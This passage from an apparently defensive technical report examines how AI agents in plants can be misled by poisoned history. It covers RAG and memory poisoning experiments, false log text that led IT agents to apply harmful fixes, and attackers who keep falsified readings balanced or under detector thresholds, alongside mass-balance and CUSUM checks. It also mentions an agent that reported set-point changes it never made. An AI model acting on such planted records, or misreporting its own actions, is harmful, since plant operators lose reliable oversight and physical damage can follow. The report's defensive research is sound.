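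Engineers know that these substitutes are rough. *Enhancement of Distribution System State Estimation Using Pruned Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) puts the maximum error of a load pseudo-measurement at 50 percent, against 2 percent for a smart meter. Engineers usually give pseudo-measurements a large σ, and therefore a small weight, which limits their influence wherever a live meter can correct them. Where no meter can, the estimator still has to use them, and the large σ makes a big error look normal. If σ is 20 percent of the load, a forecast that is 30 percent wrong is only 1.5 standard deviations out, while alarm thresholds are commonly three or more.

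Suppose a single meter shows that two streets together draw 100 kW. Forecasts based on past data are 60 kW for the first street and 40 kW for the second, but a business has moved, and the real loads are now 40 and 60. The estimator will report 60 and 40, which add up to the metered 100 kW and match both forecasts, so every residual is zero. If the second street's cable can safely carry only 50 kW, it is overloaded and the estimate does not show it. A deliberately altered load history would have the same effect as this outdated one.

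Mamudi, Stiasny and Cremer (2026), in *Sensitivity Quantification for Distribution System State Estimation*, measured how biased forecasts affect an estimate. Their model grid has 15 buses and 28 unknowns but only 17 real measurements, so they added 20 pseudo-measurements. They then shifted the forecasts by a fixed percentage of the true load and checked how often the true voltage fell within the estimator's range. It should have done so 68 percent of the time. The rate fell to about 61 percent when the forecasts were 10 percent too low and to 30 percent when they were 30 percent too low, but the estimator still reported the same confidence.

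Mamudi and colleagues designed a diagnostic to reveal misplaced confidence, but it did not detect the bias. It compares the uncertainty that the estimator assumes with the theoretical minimum, and both depend on how widely the forecast errors scatter, not on whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average. Mamudi and colleagues had honest mistakes in mind, such as putting customers in the wrong category, and did not simulate an attacker. But the calculation is the same whether the bias is accidental or deliberate.

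*Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Real-Time Unobservability* (2025) presents what it describes as the first method that explicitly guards a distribution-system state estimator against wrong statistical assumptions about its pseudo-measurements. The method makes the estimate less sensitive to such errors but does not find false records, and its designers expect users to combine it with a separate detector.

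An agent that retrieves an estimated load may receive a single number without being told how much of it came from live meters and how much from history. If the agent then compares that number with the stored load profile, the two may agree only because the estimator used the profile to produce the number.

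## How do poisoned records come to be retrieved and believed?

Poisoning means placing false or misleading records where an AI system will later retrieve them. A poisoned record affects a decision only if the system retrieves it and the model then acts on it. Experiments published since 2024 suggest that attackers can often get a false record retrieved, and that whether the model believes the record depends heavily on the other evidence available. Nearly all used false text, such as a planted document or log message, so the results apply more directly to maintenance notes and incident reports than to sensor readings.

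### One false document among true ones

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out two conditions for successfully poisoning a system that answers questions from a document database. The search must return the false text among its few results, and the model must then give the attacker's answer. Meeting the first condition does not ensure the second. In one test, text tuned only to match the question reached the model every time but produced the attacker's answer for just 2 to 6 percent of questions.

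An attacker can also rely on quantity. PoisonedRAG, an influential attack from 2024, added five false passages to the database for each question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it succeeded on 97 percent of the questions tested from Natural Questions, a standard collection of search queries with answers in Wikipedia. But the system retrieved only five passages per question, so the false ones could exclude all others. Korn (2026) points out in *Architecture Matters* that such a test does not show how a model weighs conflicting evidence.

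Zhang and colleagues therefore allowed the attacker only one false text per question. Under this limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52 to 75 percent of questions, depending on the model and the version of the attack. Their own attack used more persuasive text and succeeded on 85 to 97 percent. The attacker had to know the question and its correct answer and be able to add a text to the database, but did not need to see the database or access the model. In a plant, the question may not be hard to guess, because engineers ask much the same things after every shutdown.

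A single false text can have a large effect partly because the system often retrieves few relevant true ones alongside it. Zhang and colleagues checked 50 questions in an unpoisoned system and found that, for most of them, fewer than three of the five retrieved passages were relevant. Supplying more correct passages cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 69 to 14 percent, but the team's own attack still succeeded about 80 percent of the time. These tests used older models, from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generations.

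### How the system's design changes the result

Korn repeated the one-document attack in 2026 on four systems that all used the same newer model, GPT-5-mini. The database held 2.68 million passages from Wikipedia, and the test covered 921 questions for which an ordinary search would find a correct passage. The systems differed in how they gathered and compared evidence:

- Standard RAG puts the ten closest passages into a single prompt.
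- Agentic RAG lets the model choose its own searches and search again if it wants to.
- In the debate system, ten copies of the model each read one passage, argue over the answer and pass the discussion to another copy, which decides.
- The recursive system gives the model about 2,600 passages on the topic, which it examines by writing code and calling further copies of itself.

Korn also compared two kinds of false passage. One was a plain, naturally written error, representing the outdated or mistaken documents that any organisation accumulates. The other was the version Zhang and colleagues had designed to be retrieved and believed. The designed passage reached every system almost every time, while the plain one reached the first three systems for only about 61 percent of questions. The table excludes those misses and questions that a system got wrong even without poisoning, so it shows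 how often a false passage misled a system after reaching it.

| System | Misled by a plain false passage | Misled by a designed false passage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 49% | 82% |
| Agentic RAG | 15% | 44% |
| Debate | 45% | 46% |
| Recursive | 16% | 24% |

Standard RAG adopted even the plain error about half the time, which is a concern for any plant whose old notes contain honest mistakes. Agentic RAG did much better with the same model, probably because it could look for corroboration. The debate result is hard to interpret because Korn's version of that system gave no definite answer to 41 percent of questions even when nothing was poisoned, and it differed in some respects from the original design.

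The recursive system was the most resistant to the designed passage, but the experiment cannot show why. Its method of comparing passages may have helped, or the passage may have had less influence among 2,600 others. Neither would help with a historian query, which returns the same single value however often the agent repeats it.

### False experience in an agent's memory

Many agents keep a long-term memory of notes from earlier sessions to use in later ones. These notes can include facts, procedures and records of past tasks. Much like an incident report, a record of a past task describes a problem, what the agent did about it and whether that worked. Someone who plants a false record of success gives the agent a bad precedent to follow. Xu and colleagues list AgentPoison, MINJA and MemoryGraft among the attacks that plant records in an agent's memory and so affect its later plans or actions.

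Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, measured how often a fabricated record of a past success influences an agent when the attacker cannot change its memory directly. They put the record in outside material that the agent read during a normal task, then checked whether the agent stored it and whether it affected a later session. They tested two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes, with the same language model. OpenClaw stored the record in 32 percent of cases, and 12 percent of the stored records affected its later behaviour. For Hermes, the figures were 73 and 35 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall attack success rate of about 4 percent for OpenClaw and 26 percent for Hermes.

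Hermes stores information more freely than OpenClaw and loads its memory into the prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw consults its memory only when the model calls a search tool. Similarly, Joo and Kim found that their models mostly ignored true records unless they were in the prompt. Having an agent always read its memory increases both the benefit of accurate records and the danger of false ones.

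Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, followed planted content through each stage from storage to harm. Their benchmark has 310 cases from office work, daily life, and coding and science. They ran every case on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and language model. On average:

- the planted content entered the memory and stayed there in 84 percent of cases;
- the agent recalled it during a later task in 76 percent;
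- the agent let it shape a decision in 54 percent;
- the harmful result actually followed in 50 percent.

More attacks failed when the model was deciding whether to act on the recalled content than during storage or retrieval, but most still got through that step. No memory system was consistently safer than the others, because the effect of switching depended on the agent program and the model.

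In one example from the benchmark, a supplier's document gives payment instructions that are valid until 30 June. The agent stores the instructions without the end date, and in July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. Losing the date is enough to make a true record false, whether or not an attacker is involved. A plant's agent could easily make a similar mistake by storing a temporary set point or a bypassed alarm as the normal arrangement.

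Chen and colleagues also asked the agents to clean up their poisoned memories. The agents removed or neutralised the planted content in 86 percent of cases, but often damaged true memories that they needed to keep. In only 56 percent of cases did they both deal with the planted content and preserve the true memories. An agent that repaired a plant's history in this way could remove a false incident report but lose several genuine ones.

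### Does poison last as memory grows?

A plant's agent would carry out many tasks after reading a false record, most of them largely unrelated to it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested a situation closer to this in *MemoryDojo*. They built 155 long sequences of tasks, such as banking and travel bookings, and ran them on five memory systems. The attacker usually added text to one tool result in the first task and did nothing further.

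In sequences that stayed within one type of work, the agents retrieved some of the planted content in 33 to 90 percent of later tasks, depending on the memory system, but did what the attacker wanted in only 8 to 21 percent. Retrieval therefore led to the attacker's action about a quarter of the time or less, compared with roughly two-thirds in MemSecBench. This is probably because Chen and colleagues designed each later task so that the planted content could affect it, whereas Yang and colleagues used tasks from an existing benchmark, to which the content was often irrelevant. When Yang and colleagues tailored the planted text to each memory system, the attacker's success rate rose to between 9 and 46 percent of later tasks.

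An agent that acts on a false memory may also repeat the falsehood in its notes on that session, and a later search can return the original, the copy or both. With the unrefined text, such copies appeared in 18 to 40 percent of the later sessions that retrieved any planted content. Yang and colleagues suggest that several matching memories can make a planted instruction look like established practice, though these memories would not be independent evidence because they all came from one source. Joo and Kim's agent reported set-point changes it had never made, and false reports like these could start the same process without an attacker.

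A long genuine history weakens the effect. When Yang and colleagues filled the agents' memories with about 50 earlier conversations before the tasks began, the planted content had more competition, and the agents did what the attacker wanted in no more than about 5 percent of later tasks. The attacker never succeeded against one memory system but still succeeded at least once in 45 percent of the sequences against another, which matters because a single wrong action in an industrial plant could cause damage.

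### IT agents misled by their own logs

The closest published parallel to an agent reading a plant's history comes from computer operations. Companies use agents to read the telemetry of a website or service (event logs, performance figures and traces of requests) and work out why it is failing. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested whether outsiders could mislead such agents. The attacker had no account and no knowledge of the system's internals, but could get text into the logs because logs often record part of what outside users send.

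The planted text gave a plausible but wrong cause for a fault and suggested a fix. Pasquini and colleagues ran 180 trials with two agent designs on a model social network, online shop and hotel booking service. In 90 percent of the trials, the agent proposed or carried out the fix the attacker wanted. These fixes installed software from an untrusted source, returned a program to a version with known security flaws, or weakened a security setting. The rate was lowest, at 82 percent, for the hotel service, whose telemetry garbled the planted text.

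When Pasquini and colleagues replaced the false explanations with standard prompt injections, which give the agent direct orders, none of the attacks succeeded. The agent recognised the text as malicious in about half of these trials. The false explanations worked because they appeared to help with the agent's existing task.

Some agents also made the false diagnosis more convincing. In one case the planted text blamed an outdated web server, and the agent looked up the server's exact version and included it in its report. The version number was accurate, so an engineer who checked it might have trusted the false diagnosis too. Human review is therefore a weaker safeguard if the reviewer checks only the facts the agent presents.

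As a defence, Pasquini and colleagues sanitized the telemetry before the agent read it. They identified the fields that outsiders could fill, such as a username, and had a program replace their contents with neutral labels. When they repeated the attacks, none succeeded, and the agents did their ordinary work about as well as before. The defence can fail if a field is missed during setup or if a log entry has no regular structure. It also does not protect against someone who can alter the agent's other sources.

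The 90 percent figure may not hold for current agents, because the tests used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 was somewhat more resistant than GPT-4o. Sanitizing depends less on the model, since the planted text never reaches it. But it would be hard to apply to maintenance notes, because the agent needs the text that people type.

### What an agent can check for itself

These results do not explain why the same agent rejects some false records and accepts others. *Poisoned Playbooks* (Park, Choi and Nam, 2026) offers an explanation based on agents that analyse software vulnerabilities. These agents retrieve write-ups from public websites, where anyone can post. Park and colleagues planted one false write-up for each problem and recorded whether the agent's strategy came to depend on it.

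The newer of two Claude models was tested with false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. Three were well known, and the model rejected the claims about them. Seven were too recent to be in its training data, and the model accepted all seven false claims, which concerned how software behaves while running. An earlier version of the model had accepted the false claim about the remaining vulnerability, but the newer one rejected it because it knew how that software worked.

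Park and colleagues call the dividing line the verification boundary. Where a claim falls depends on the evidence in front of the agent and on what the model already knows:

- If the agent can test the claim against local evidence, such as source code or a configuration file, it reliably rejects a false one once it has examined that evidence.
- If local evidence does not settle the matter but the model's general knowledge might, the result varies from model to model.
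- If neither is enough, the agent tends to accept the claim. All the tested models did so.

This explanation is plausible, but the perfect score on the seven recent vulnerabilities overstates the support for it. Park and colleagues assigned the categories partly by looking at which claims the models had accepted, which guaranteed some of the agreement. A separate case provides cleaner evidence. Models from three companies, given no competing source, all accepted a false claim about how a database behaves. In a full run with tools, an agent retrieved the same false write-up but also found program code that contradicted it, and rejected the claim.

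The boundary also depends on how thoroughly the agent checks. None of the agents tried to settle the doubtful claims by checking the exact software version or running the component. A more capable model may know more and think of more checks, but it cannot obtain a missing measurement by reasoning alone.

### Asking for verification and adding sources

Park and colleagues tried two defences. The first was to instruct the agent to separate the claims it could verify from those it could not. On five challenges where the agent had always accepted the false claim, this reduced acceptance to zero or nearly zero. The agent marked the claim as unverified and went back to the source code. This worked because the source code was available. Without such evidence, the instruction may make an agent more cautious but cannot reveal the right answer.

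The other defence was to retrieve several sources and compare them. Park and colleagues report that this substantially reduced acceptance when correct documents were available, though they give no figure. It failed when there were none. They also warn that an attacker could plant several false documents that agree, but they did not test this. Some methods can guarantee a correct answer, but only while the number of false passages stays below a set limit.

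In a plant, records that seem independent may come from a single source. An agent could find the same false tank level in the plant's historian, the company-wide historian and last night's export because the last two are copies of the first. Comparing the three could reveal a change made to one copy, but not a value that was already false when it was copied.

An agent on the business network usually cannot look at the tank either. It may have enough general knowledge to rule out a level of 400 metres, but not to decide whether the level at 2 a.m. today was 3.1 or 5.1 metres. Unless it has other records that bear on the level, the reading falls on the wrong side of Park and colleagues' boundary. This is an inference from tests on software, since none of the experiments in this section gave an agent false sensor values.

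### False text and false numbers

Filters for false text work best when the text looks suspicious. Dash and colleagues tested four filters built to detect prompt injection. The best one caught 84 percent of the attacks that contained explicit commands or similar signs, but only 42 percent of those that read like ordinary facts or past experience. Adapting it to memory poisoning did not help. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the detector. It caught 95 percent of crude injected instructions but only 10 percent of their persuasive false texts, and it wrongly flagged a fifth of the genuine texts.

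Xu and colleagues, who surveyed 135 studies, see a recurring weakness in that many defences still look for something abnormal, while attackers increasingly write fluent text that fits its surroundings. The researchers also found 42 attacks that begin by altering the stored material, but only four defences that work mainly at that stage, including two that trace a wrong answer back to the document that caused it.

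These filters cannot detect a false sensor value if it is plausible. A simple range check would catch an impossible level or a sudden jump, but it cannot distinguish a true reading of 3.1 metres from a false one. Sanitizing does not solve the problem either. Pasquini and colleagues could hide usernames because an agent rarely needs them to diagnose a fault, but an agent deciding whether to fill a tank needs the level.

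False numbers have two limitations for an attacker. The text planted in the IT logs supplied both a cause and a remedy, but someone who falsifies a tank level has to predict what the agent will conclude from it and do. A false level also has to be consistent with other measurements. A false maintenance note can describe a repair that left no other trace, but water that enters a tank must either leave it or raise the level, so true flow records can contradict a false level even if it looks plausible on its own.

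## How can mass balance and other physical laws test retrieved history?

Physical laws link a plant's readings to one another, so true records of some quantities can expose a false record of another. In a storage tank, for example, inflow minus outflow must equal the change in the tank's contents, which is known as mass balance. An agent that retrieves the flow and level records can check whether they agree using only data from the historian. The check misses a falsification if someone has altered the records so that they still agree.

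### The tank example worked through

In the earlier example, the historian recorded six hours of inflow at 120 m³/h and outflow at 100 m³/h, and a 0.4 m rise in a tank with a cross-section of 50 m². The flows add up to 720 m³ in and 600 m³ out, so the tank should have gained 120 m³, enough to raise the level by 2.4 m. The recorded rise accounts for only 20 m³, which leaves an imbalance of 100 m³.

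Real instruments never agree exactly, so the agent needs to know how large an imbalance ordinary errors could cause. Suppose the standard error is 1 percent on each flow total (7.2 m³ and 6.0 m³) and 1 cm on each of the two level readings (0.5 m³ each). Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(7.2² + 6.0² + 0.5² + 0.5²) ≈ 9.4 m³

The imbalance is therefore about 10.6 standard deviations, which unaltered readings from instruments of this quality would almost never produce. A common alarm limit is three standard deviations, or 28 m³ here. A false level reading could stay under that limit if it were off by less than about 56 cm.

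The calculation shows that something is wrong, but several different faults would produce the same 100 m³:

| Possible explanation | True level now |
|---|---|
| The latest level reading is 2 m too low | 2 m above the record |
| The level reading from six hours ago is 2 m too high | As recorded |
| The inflow record is 16.7 m³/h too high | As recorded |
| The outflow record is 16.7 m³/h too low | As recorded |
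| Water is escaping at 16.7 m³/h | As recorded |

The operator wants to know whether the inflow can be increased. More inflow could make the tank overflow if the latest level reading is false, and would add to the water lost if the tank is leaking. The agent can't tell from these three records which explanation is right, so it should advise against the change until someone has checked the tank.

### When false records balance

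If the recorded inflow had instead been 103.3 m³/h while the true inflow was still 120 m³/h, the historian would show 620 m³ in, 600 m³ out and a gain of 20 m³. The records would balance, but the recorded level would still be 2 m too low. This corresponds to the condition a = Hc for power grids, where false changes that obey the physical law leave the imbalance unchanged.

A mass balance also tests only the change in level. If every level reading in the six hours is 2 m too low, the recorded rise is still correct and the balance holds. A window that includes the start of the error would reveal it, because the recorded level would drop by 2 m with no matching outflow. An agent that retrieves only the latest six hours could miss it.

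Replayed data can also pass a mass balance check, because readings that balanced when the sensors took them will still balance when they are replayed. Stuxnet, for example, replayed earlier sensor readings.

### Data reconciliation

Chemical engineers have used mass balances to find faulty instruments since the 1960s, in a method they call data reconciliation. Tamhane and Mah (1985), in *Data Reconciliation and Gross Error Detection in Chemical Process Networks*, set out its mathematics for a whole plant with many tanks, reactors and pipes. In the notation of Gerber, Auret and Aldrich, in *The Application of Classification Methods to the Gross Error Detection Problem* (2014), the true values x satisfy

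Ax = 0

Each row of the matrix A is one balance, with a plus sign for each flow in and a minus sign for each flow out. The measured values y contain errors, so they usually leave an imbalance, r = Ay. If Q is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, the covariance of r is AQAᵀ, and the test statistic is

T = rᵀ(AQAᵀ)⁻¹r

As in state estimation, engineers compare T with a chi-square threshold, here with one degree of freedom for each balance. For the tank, y is the list 720, 600, 20, and A is the single row 1, −1, −1. The imbalance r is 100 and its variance is 88.3, so T is about 113, well above the 5 percent threshold of 3.84 for one balance.

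The next step adjusts the readings until they balance, using weighted least squares as a state estimator does:

x̂ = y − QAᵀ(AQAᵀ)⁻¹Ay

For the tank, this formula gives about 661 m³ in, 641 m³ out and a gain of just under 21 m³. The level sensor has the smallest expected error, so the calculation leaves the false level almost unchanged (a rise of 0.41 m instead of 0.40 m) and adjusts the true flows. These reconciled values balance perfectly, so an agent that retrieved them would find no sign of the problem.

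The adjustment is sound only when the errors are random. Sjulstad, Monteiro and Grimstad (2024) note in *Flow Fusion* that this assumption often fails in industry because some bias tends to remain even after calibration. Engineers therefore test for large errors first and remove the readings that contain them.

Finding those readings requires more than one balance. Tamhane and Mah showed that when total mass is the only constraint, every reading gets the same fault score. In the tank example, the inflow, outflow and change in level would each score 10.6.

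Tamhane and Mah also worked through a case in which extra balances helped. A process unit had two streams entering and two leaving, and its total mass balance was off by only 0.6 standard deviations, so nothing looked wrong. But each stream contained three chemicals in known proportions, and each chemical had to balance too. The three chemical balances also passed when tested separately, because errors in two of the streams nearly cancelled. Testing them together gave a chi-square value of 8.46, above the threshold of 7.81, and the fault scores for individual readings pointed to those two streams.

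Sjulstad and colleagues describe a similar difficulty on a working Norwegian oil field. Each well had three sources for its flow: a physical meter, a simulation and a machine-learning model. In the spring of 2021, the simulation for one well repeatedly reported no flow while the well was producing. The false zeros shifted the reconciled flow towards zero, and the test then flagged the other two sources as well. The test had identified the right well, but singling out the simulation as the faulty source required additional rules based on what engineers expected the well to produce.

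### Energy, electricity and pressure

Energy balances extend the method to temperatures. Tamhane and Mah treat energy as another component that each stream carries. In a heat exchanger, the heat leaving the hot stream must equal the heat entering the cold stream plus losses. Engineers usually calculate each heat flow from a mass flow and a temperature change, so one balance can test flow meters and thermometers against each other. A chemical reaction that releases or absorbs heat needs its own term in the balance.

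Kirchhoff's laws provide the same kind of test for electrical records. The total current entering a junction must equal the total leaving it, and the voltage changes around any closed loop must add up to zero. If the records show 100 amperes entering a junction and only 60 leaving, a meter is wrong, a record is false or some current has an unrecorded path. The test has to use the readings themselves, because a grid's state estimator builds these laws into its measurement model, H, and its output will satisfy them whether or not the readings were true.

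Pressure can reveal an error that mass balance misses, such as a level record that has been 2 m too low all along. Mass balance tests only changes in level, but the pressure at the bottom of a tank is proportional to the depth of the liquid, so it can test the level itself. *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties (Extended Version)* (2018) uses this relation to link a level sensor and a pressure sensor in a model of a water tank. The test requires a separate pressure reading, because some level sensors work by measuring pressure, and comparing such a sensor with its own pressure signal would not reveal the error.

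### Adding up small deviations

A falsehood can also be too small for a single test to detect. Suppose the recorded level falls a further 8 cm (4 m³) below the true level every hour. Under the same assumptions about errors, the hourly imbalance has a standard deviation of about 1.7 m³, so the alarm limit is 5.1 m³ and the record will probably pass each hourly test. After a day, the recorded level is nearly 2 m too low.

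The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, is designed for this problem. In the version that Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016), use, a program starts with S = 0 and updates it at every step:

S(new) = max(0, S + |r| − δ)

Here r is the difference between the reading and the value the physical model predicts, and δ is an allowance for ordinary error. The program raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, then resets S to zero. With an allowance of 2 m³ and a threshold of 9 m³, the slowly falling tank record would add about 2 m³ to S each hour and trigger the alarm in the fifth hour, when the recorded level would be 40 cm wrong.

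The allowance is hard to choose. Murguia and Ruths (2017) explain in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* that if it is too small, ordinary measurement noise makes the sum grow until it crosses any threshold. A biased meter can do the same. If the tank's inflow meter read 2 percent high, it would create an imbalance of 2.4 m³ each hour and, with the settings above, trigger a false alarm within a day. A larger allowance would prevent this but would also let a falsifier alter the record faster without triggering an alarm.

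An agent could instead test one long window, but that helps only if the meter errors are random. Random errors partly cancel over time, whereas a constant bias adds up as fast as the falsehood does. The table shows the imbalance from the slowly falling record, in standard deviations, when the 1 percent flow error is drawn afresh each hour and when it is fixed for the whole window.

| Window | False imbalance | If flow errors are random each hour | If flow errors are constant |
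|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 m³ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 hours | 24 m³ | 6.2 | 2.6 |
| 24 hours | 96 m³ | 12.5 | 2.6 |

With a constant bias, the longer window helps very little, and the imbalance never reaches the three-standard-deviation limit. A longer window can even hide a sudden falsehood. The 100 m³ imbalance in the original example is 10.6 standard deviations over six hours, but only 2.7 over a day at the same flow rates. An agent that chose a full day to be thorough could miss the imbalance, so it makes sense to test several window lengths.

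### How much damage can an undetected attacker do?

Researchers often judge a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Urbina and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who knows the model and the threshold and always stays below the threshold. The detector never catches this attacker, so they measured how much harm the attacker could do and compared it with how often the detector gave false alarms.

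The experiment used a tank in a room-sized water treatment plant. The controller closes the inlet when the level reading reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so it overflows only if the reading is at least 0.3 m too low. The detector used mass balance to predict the level each second. Across 20 undetected attacks that lasted about 40 minutes each, a test that checked each reading separately allowed large spills unless its threshold was so low that it often raised false alarms. CUSUM, which accumulates prediction errors over time, prevented a spill with an average of 170 minutes between false alarms.

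That is still about eight false alarms a day from one tank. Operators in a control room with dozens of tanks would struggle to investigate them all, and an agent that received so many might need to rank them. The experiment nonetheless shows that a physical check can limit the harm from an attack it doesn't detect.

The limit depends on how well the model describes the process. A tank's mass balance is simple and accurate, but the acidity of the water is harder to model. Urbina and colleagues found that an undetected attacker could bring the acidity to a damaging level in under three minutes against a simpler model and in just over five minutes against the best one. The better model delayed the attacker, who could still always reach that level given enough time.

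A check may also be too insensitive to prevent harm. In *Grounds for Suspicion*, Azzam, Pasquale and colleagues (2021) simulated a chemical reactor whose level reading slowly drifted from the true level. A chi-square detector raised no alarm before the reactor overflowed, 34 hours after the drift began. They propose calculating whether an undetected attack could have brought the plant close to danger and, if so, warning the operators even without evidence of an attack.

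An agent could apply this idea to the tank by adding a margin to the recorded level before comparing it with the overflow height. The margin would be roughly 56 cm, because the true level could be that far above the record even when the six-hour balance holds and no alarm goes off. This margin is valid only if the flow records and the starting level are true.

An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can defeat even this protection by making the readings match the expected behaviour exactly while the plant does something else, as Urbina and colleagues point out. Someone with permission to edit all of a historian's tags could similarly make its stored records match the expected behaviour.

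### Tests on the SWaT water plant

Much of the evidence on physical invariants comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for security experiments. They published recordings of its normal operation and of attacks on it, so other groups can test their detectors on the same data.

The simplest rules link a device's state to a reading. If an inlet valve is open, the flow meter behind it should show flow. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018) combines such rules with a mass balance for each tank, which predicts the next level from the current level and the tank's inflow and outflow. The researchers set the alarm thresholds by experiment.

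*Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) applies similar rules to the recorded attacks. In one, the attacker lowered a tank's level reading by 1 mm per second while the metered flows were filling the tank, and the mass balance revealed the contradiction. This resembles the tank example, except that the live readings were already false when the historian recorded them.

Another attack in the same recordings turned off a pump, but water kept flowing because a standby pump took over. The rule linking the first pump to the flow meter failed, although both readings were apparently true. A rule may therefore fail because it leaves out some equipment rather than because a record is false.

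The same detector includes a constant in each tank balance to account for unmetered losses and sensor bias. Without it, a small permanent leak would keep triggering alarms. But if engineers estimated the constant from history that was already false, the detector could treat the false data as normal.

Writing rules by hand is slow. *Towards Systematically Deriving Defence Mechanisms from Functional Requirements of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) derives them from descriptions of what the plant should do, and reports that they detected two test attacks on the SWaT plant itself. *INVARLLM* (2024) uses a language model to help extract possible invariants, then keeps those with strong statistical support in the plant's data. This statistical check helps guard against invariants the model made up, although it relies on true data.

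Some good results on SWaT don't concern false readings. *SRLR* (Zhou, Sourav and colleagues, 2025) recovers a controller's logic from its inputs and outputs, and uses it to detect changes in the controller's behaviour. The paper explicitly assumes that nobody has modified the sensor readings. If someone had, a healthy controller would respond correctly to the false values, and its behaviour would still match the recovered logic.

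### GridAnchor: checking what agents report

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) used physical checks to supervise AI agents. The study simulated a rural power grid with 99 buses and three agents: one forecast demand and renewable output, one estimated voltages, and a small language model decided how to use batteries and when to cut renewable generation. GridAnchor compared the agents' numerical claims with one another, with meter readings and with a simplified model of the grid. One test, a power balance, checked whether the forecast loads and generation, plus losses, matched the power measured at the substation.

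The researchers inserted errors into the agents' messages, such as wrong units, swapped locations and outdated values, and scored how well each detector separated false messages from acceptable ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would score about 0.04. GridAnchor scored 0.846 and the best of six other detectors scored 0.837, a difference too small to be meaningful. One of those six, which recomputed the agents' outputs and looked for disagreement, scored 0.874 when it was given the threshold for how large an error counted as false.

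Physics helped most where it constrained the answer. GridAnchor was the best detector for voltage estimates and control actions. In a single training run, removing the physical comparisons lowered its overall score from 0.875 to 0.773. GridAnchor was weaker on forecasts because the demand at one bus has little effect on the available measurements.

GridAnchor scored only 0.224 on messages that were out of date but internally consistent, and 0.438 on slow drifts. An hour-old message can satisfy the laws of physics because it was true an hour ago. The result for out-of-date messages is the most relevant to false history, since a replayed or wrongly dated series could also satisfy those laws. The detector that recomputed outputs did much better on these errors, but it could use correct inputs. If the history behind those inputs were false, recomputing would tend to reproduce the false answer.

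Bahi and Masrur also let the agents control the simulated grid for 16 days. Without protection, voltages were outside the safe range in 0.07 percent of cases, counting each bus at each 15-minute step. GridAnchor reduced this to zero, while a conventional bad-data test with the same correction procedure reduced it to 0.0002 percent. A plant could therefore get most of the benefit from a simple check, provided it follows alarms with a sound correction procedure.

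The experiment is limited as evidence about poisoned records because the errors were inserted in the agents' messages, not in the measurements GridAnchor used to check them, and because it was run only in simulation. GridAnchor also needs recent clean logs for calibration, and operators who suspect their plant's history is false may not know which logs are clean. Bahi and Masrur say engineers must repeat the calibration after any change to the grid, the meters or the agents.

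### How an agent should run the check

A fixed program should calculate the balance every time the agent retrieves the relevant tags. Language models can do the arithmetic, but they may skip it, just as the model in Fu and Gabriel's early prototype sometimes skipped its lookups. A fixed program also gives the same result for the same data, which makes a disputed answer easier to investigate.

The program needs raw readings, because reconciled values have already been adjusted to balance and would always pass the check. The data would also always pass if the historian's outflow tag were calculated from the inflow and the level. Before anyone relies on the check, an engineer should confirm where each tag gets its values.

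Units and times matter as much as the values. An inflow recorded in litres per second will be 3.6 times too small if the program reads it as cubic metres per hour. The level readings should come from the exact start and end of the period covered by the flow totals. In the tank example, the recorded flows fill the tank at 20 m³/h, so taking the final level an hour late would add an error of 20 m³, or about two standard deviations.

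The expected errors should come from calibration records or instrument specifications, and the agent should not be able to change them. If the assumed error on each flow total were 5 percent instead of 1 percent, the 100 m³ imbalance would be only 2.1 standard deviations and the records would pass the test. A model trying to reconcile conflicting evidence might adopt the larger error as a reasonable assumption.

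When readings are missing, the program should return no verdict. Filling a gap with zeros can create a false imbalance, and filling it with an estimate based on the other readings can hide a real one. A historian can return the values on either side of a gap, which may be adequate for a tank whose level changes slowly but not for a pump that switches on and off. Every report of the result, including the one the operator sees, should distinguish "not tested" from "passed".

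A passing result also needs careful wording. For the tank, the program might list the tags it used and report that the flows and level agree within 28 m³ over six hours, but it should not report that the level is correct. The agent can explain the result in plain language but should pass on the program's figures unchanged.

### What balances cannot reach

A mass balance can't expose a false record if one of its flows is unmeasured. Suppose the tank's outflow has no meter. The recorded inflow of 720 m³ and gain of 20 m³ would imply an outflow of 700 m³, or 116.7 m³/h, and a different false level would imply a different outflow. Because the balance is needed to calculate the missing flow, it can't also test the level. Tamhane and Mah show that in a larger network, even the missing flows can't be calculated if the unmeasured pipes form a closed loop, because water could circulate around the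 loop at any rate without affecting the other readings.

A real leak makes the balance fail even when every reading is true. So does an overflowing tank, because its level stays at the rim while the meters show more water entering than leaving through the pipe. An agent that treated every imbalance as a faulty sensor could dismiss the best evidence of a spill. Tamhane and Mah describe a procedure that treats a leak, a build-up of material or a mistake in the balance itself as a possible cause when no faulty stream measurement explains the imbalance, and someone may have to inspect the site to find out which it is.

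Most maintenance notes contain nothing that a physical law can test. If a technician drained the tank on Tuesday, as a note claims, the level readings should show a fall, but inspecting a valve and finding it sound may leave no trace in the readings. Notes can also change how an agent interprets a failed balance. If an old entry lists the inflow meter as reading 16 percent high, correcting for that error would make the tank's records agree almost exactly. The entry might be right, or someone might have replaced the meter since. The mass balance cannot settle the question, because the corrected records would agree in either case.

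## How much redundancy is enough?

Redundant readings can expose a false record, and with enough of them a program can also work out which record is false. Whether a plant has enough depends more on how many readings respond to each possible change in the plant, and whether those readings reach the agent by separate routes, than on the total number of sensors.

### A rule for counting readings

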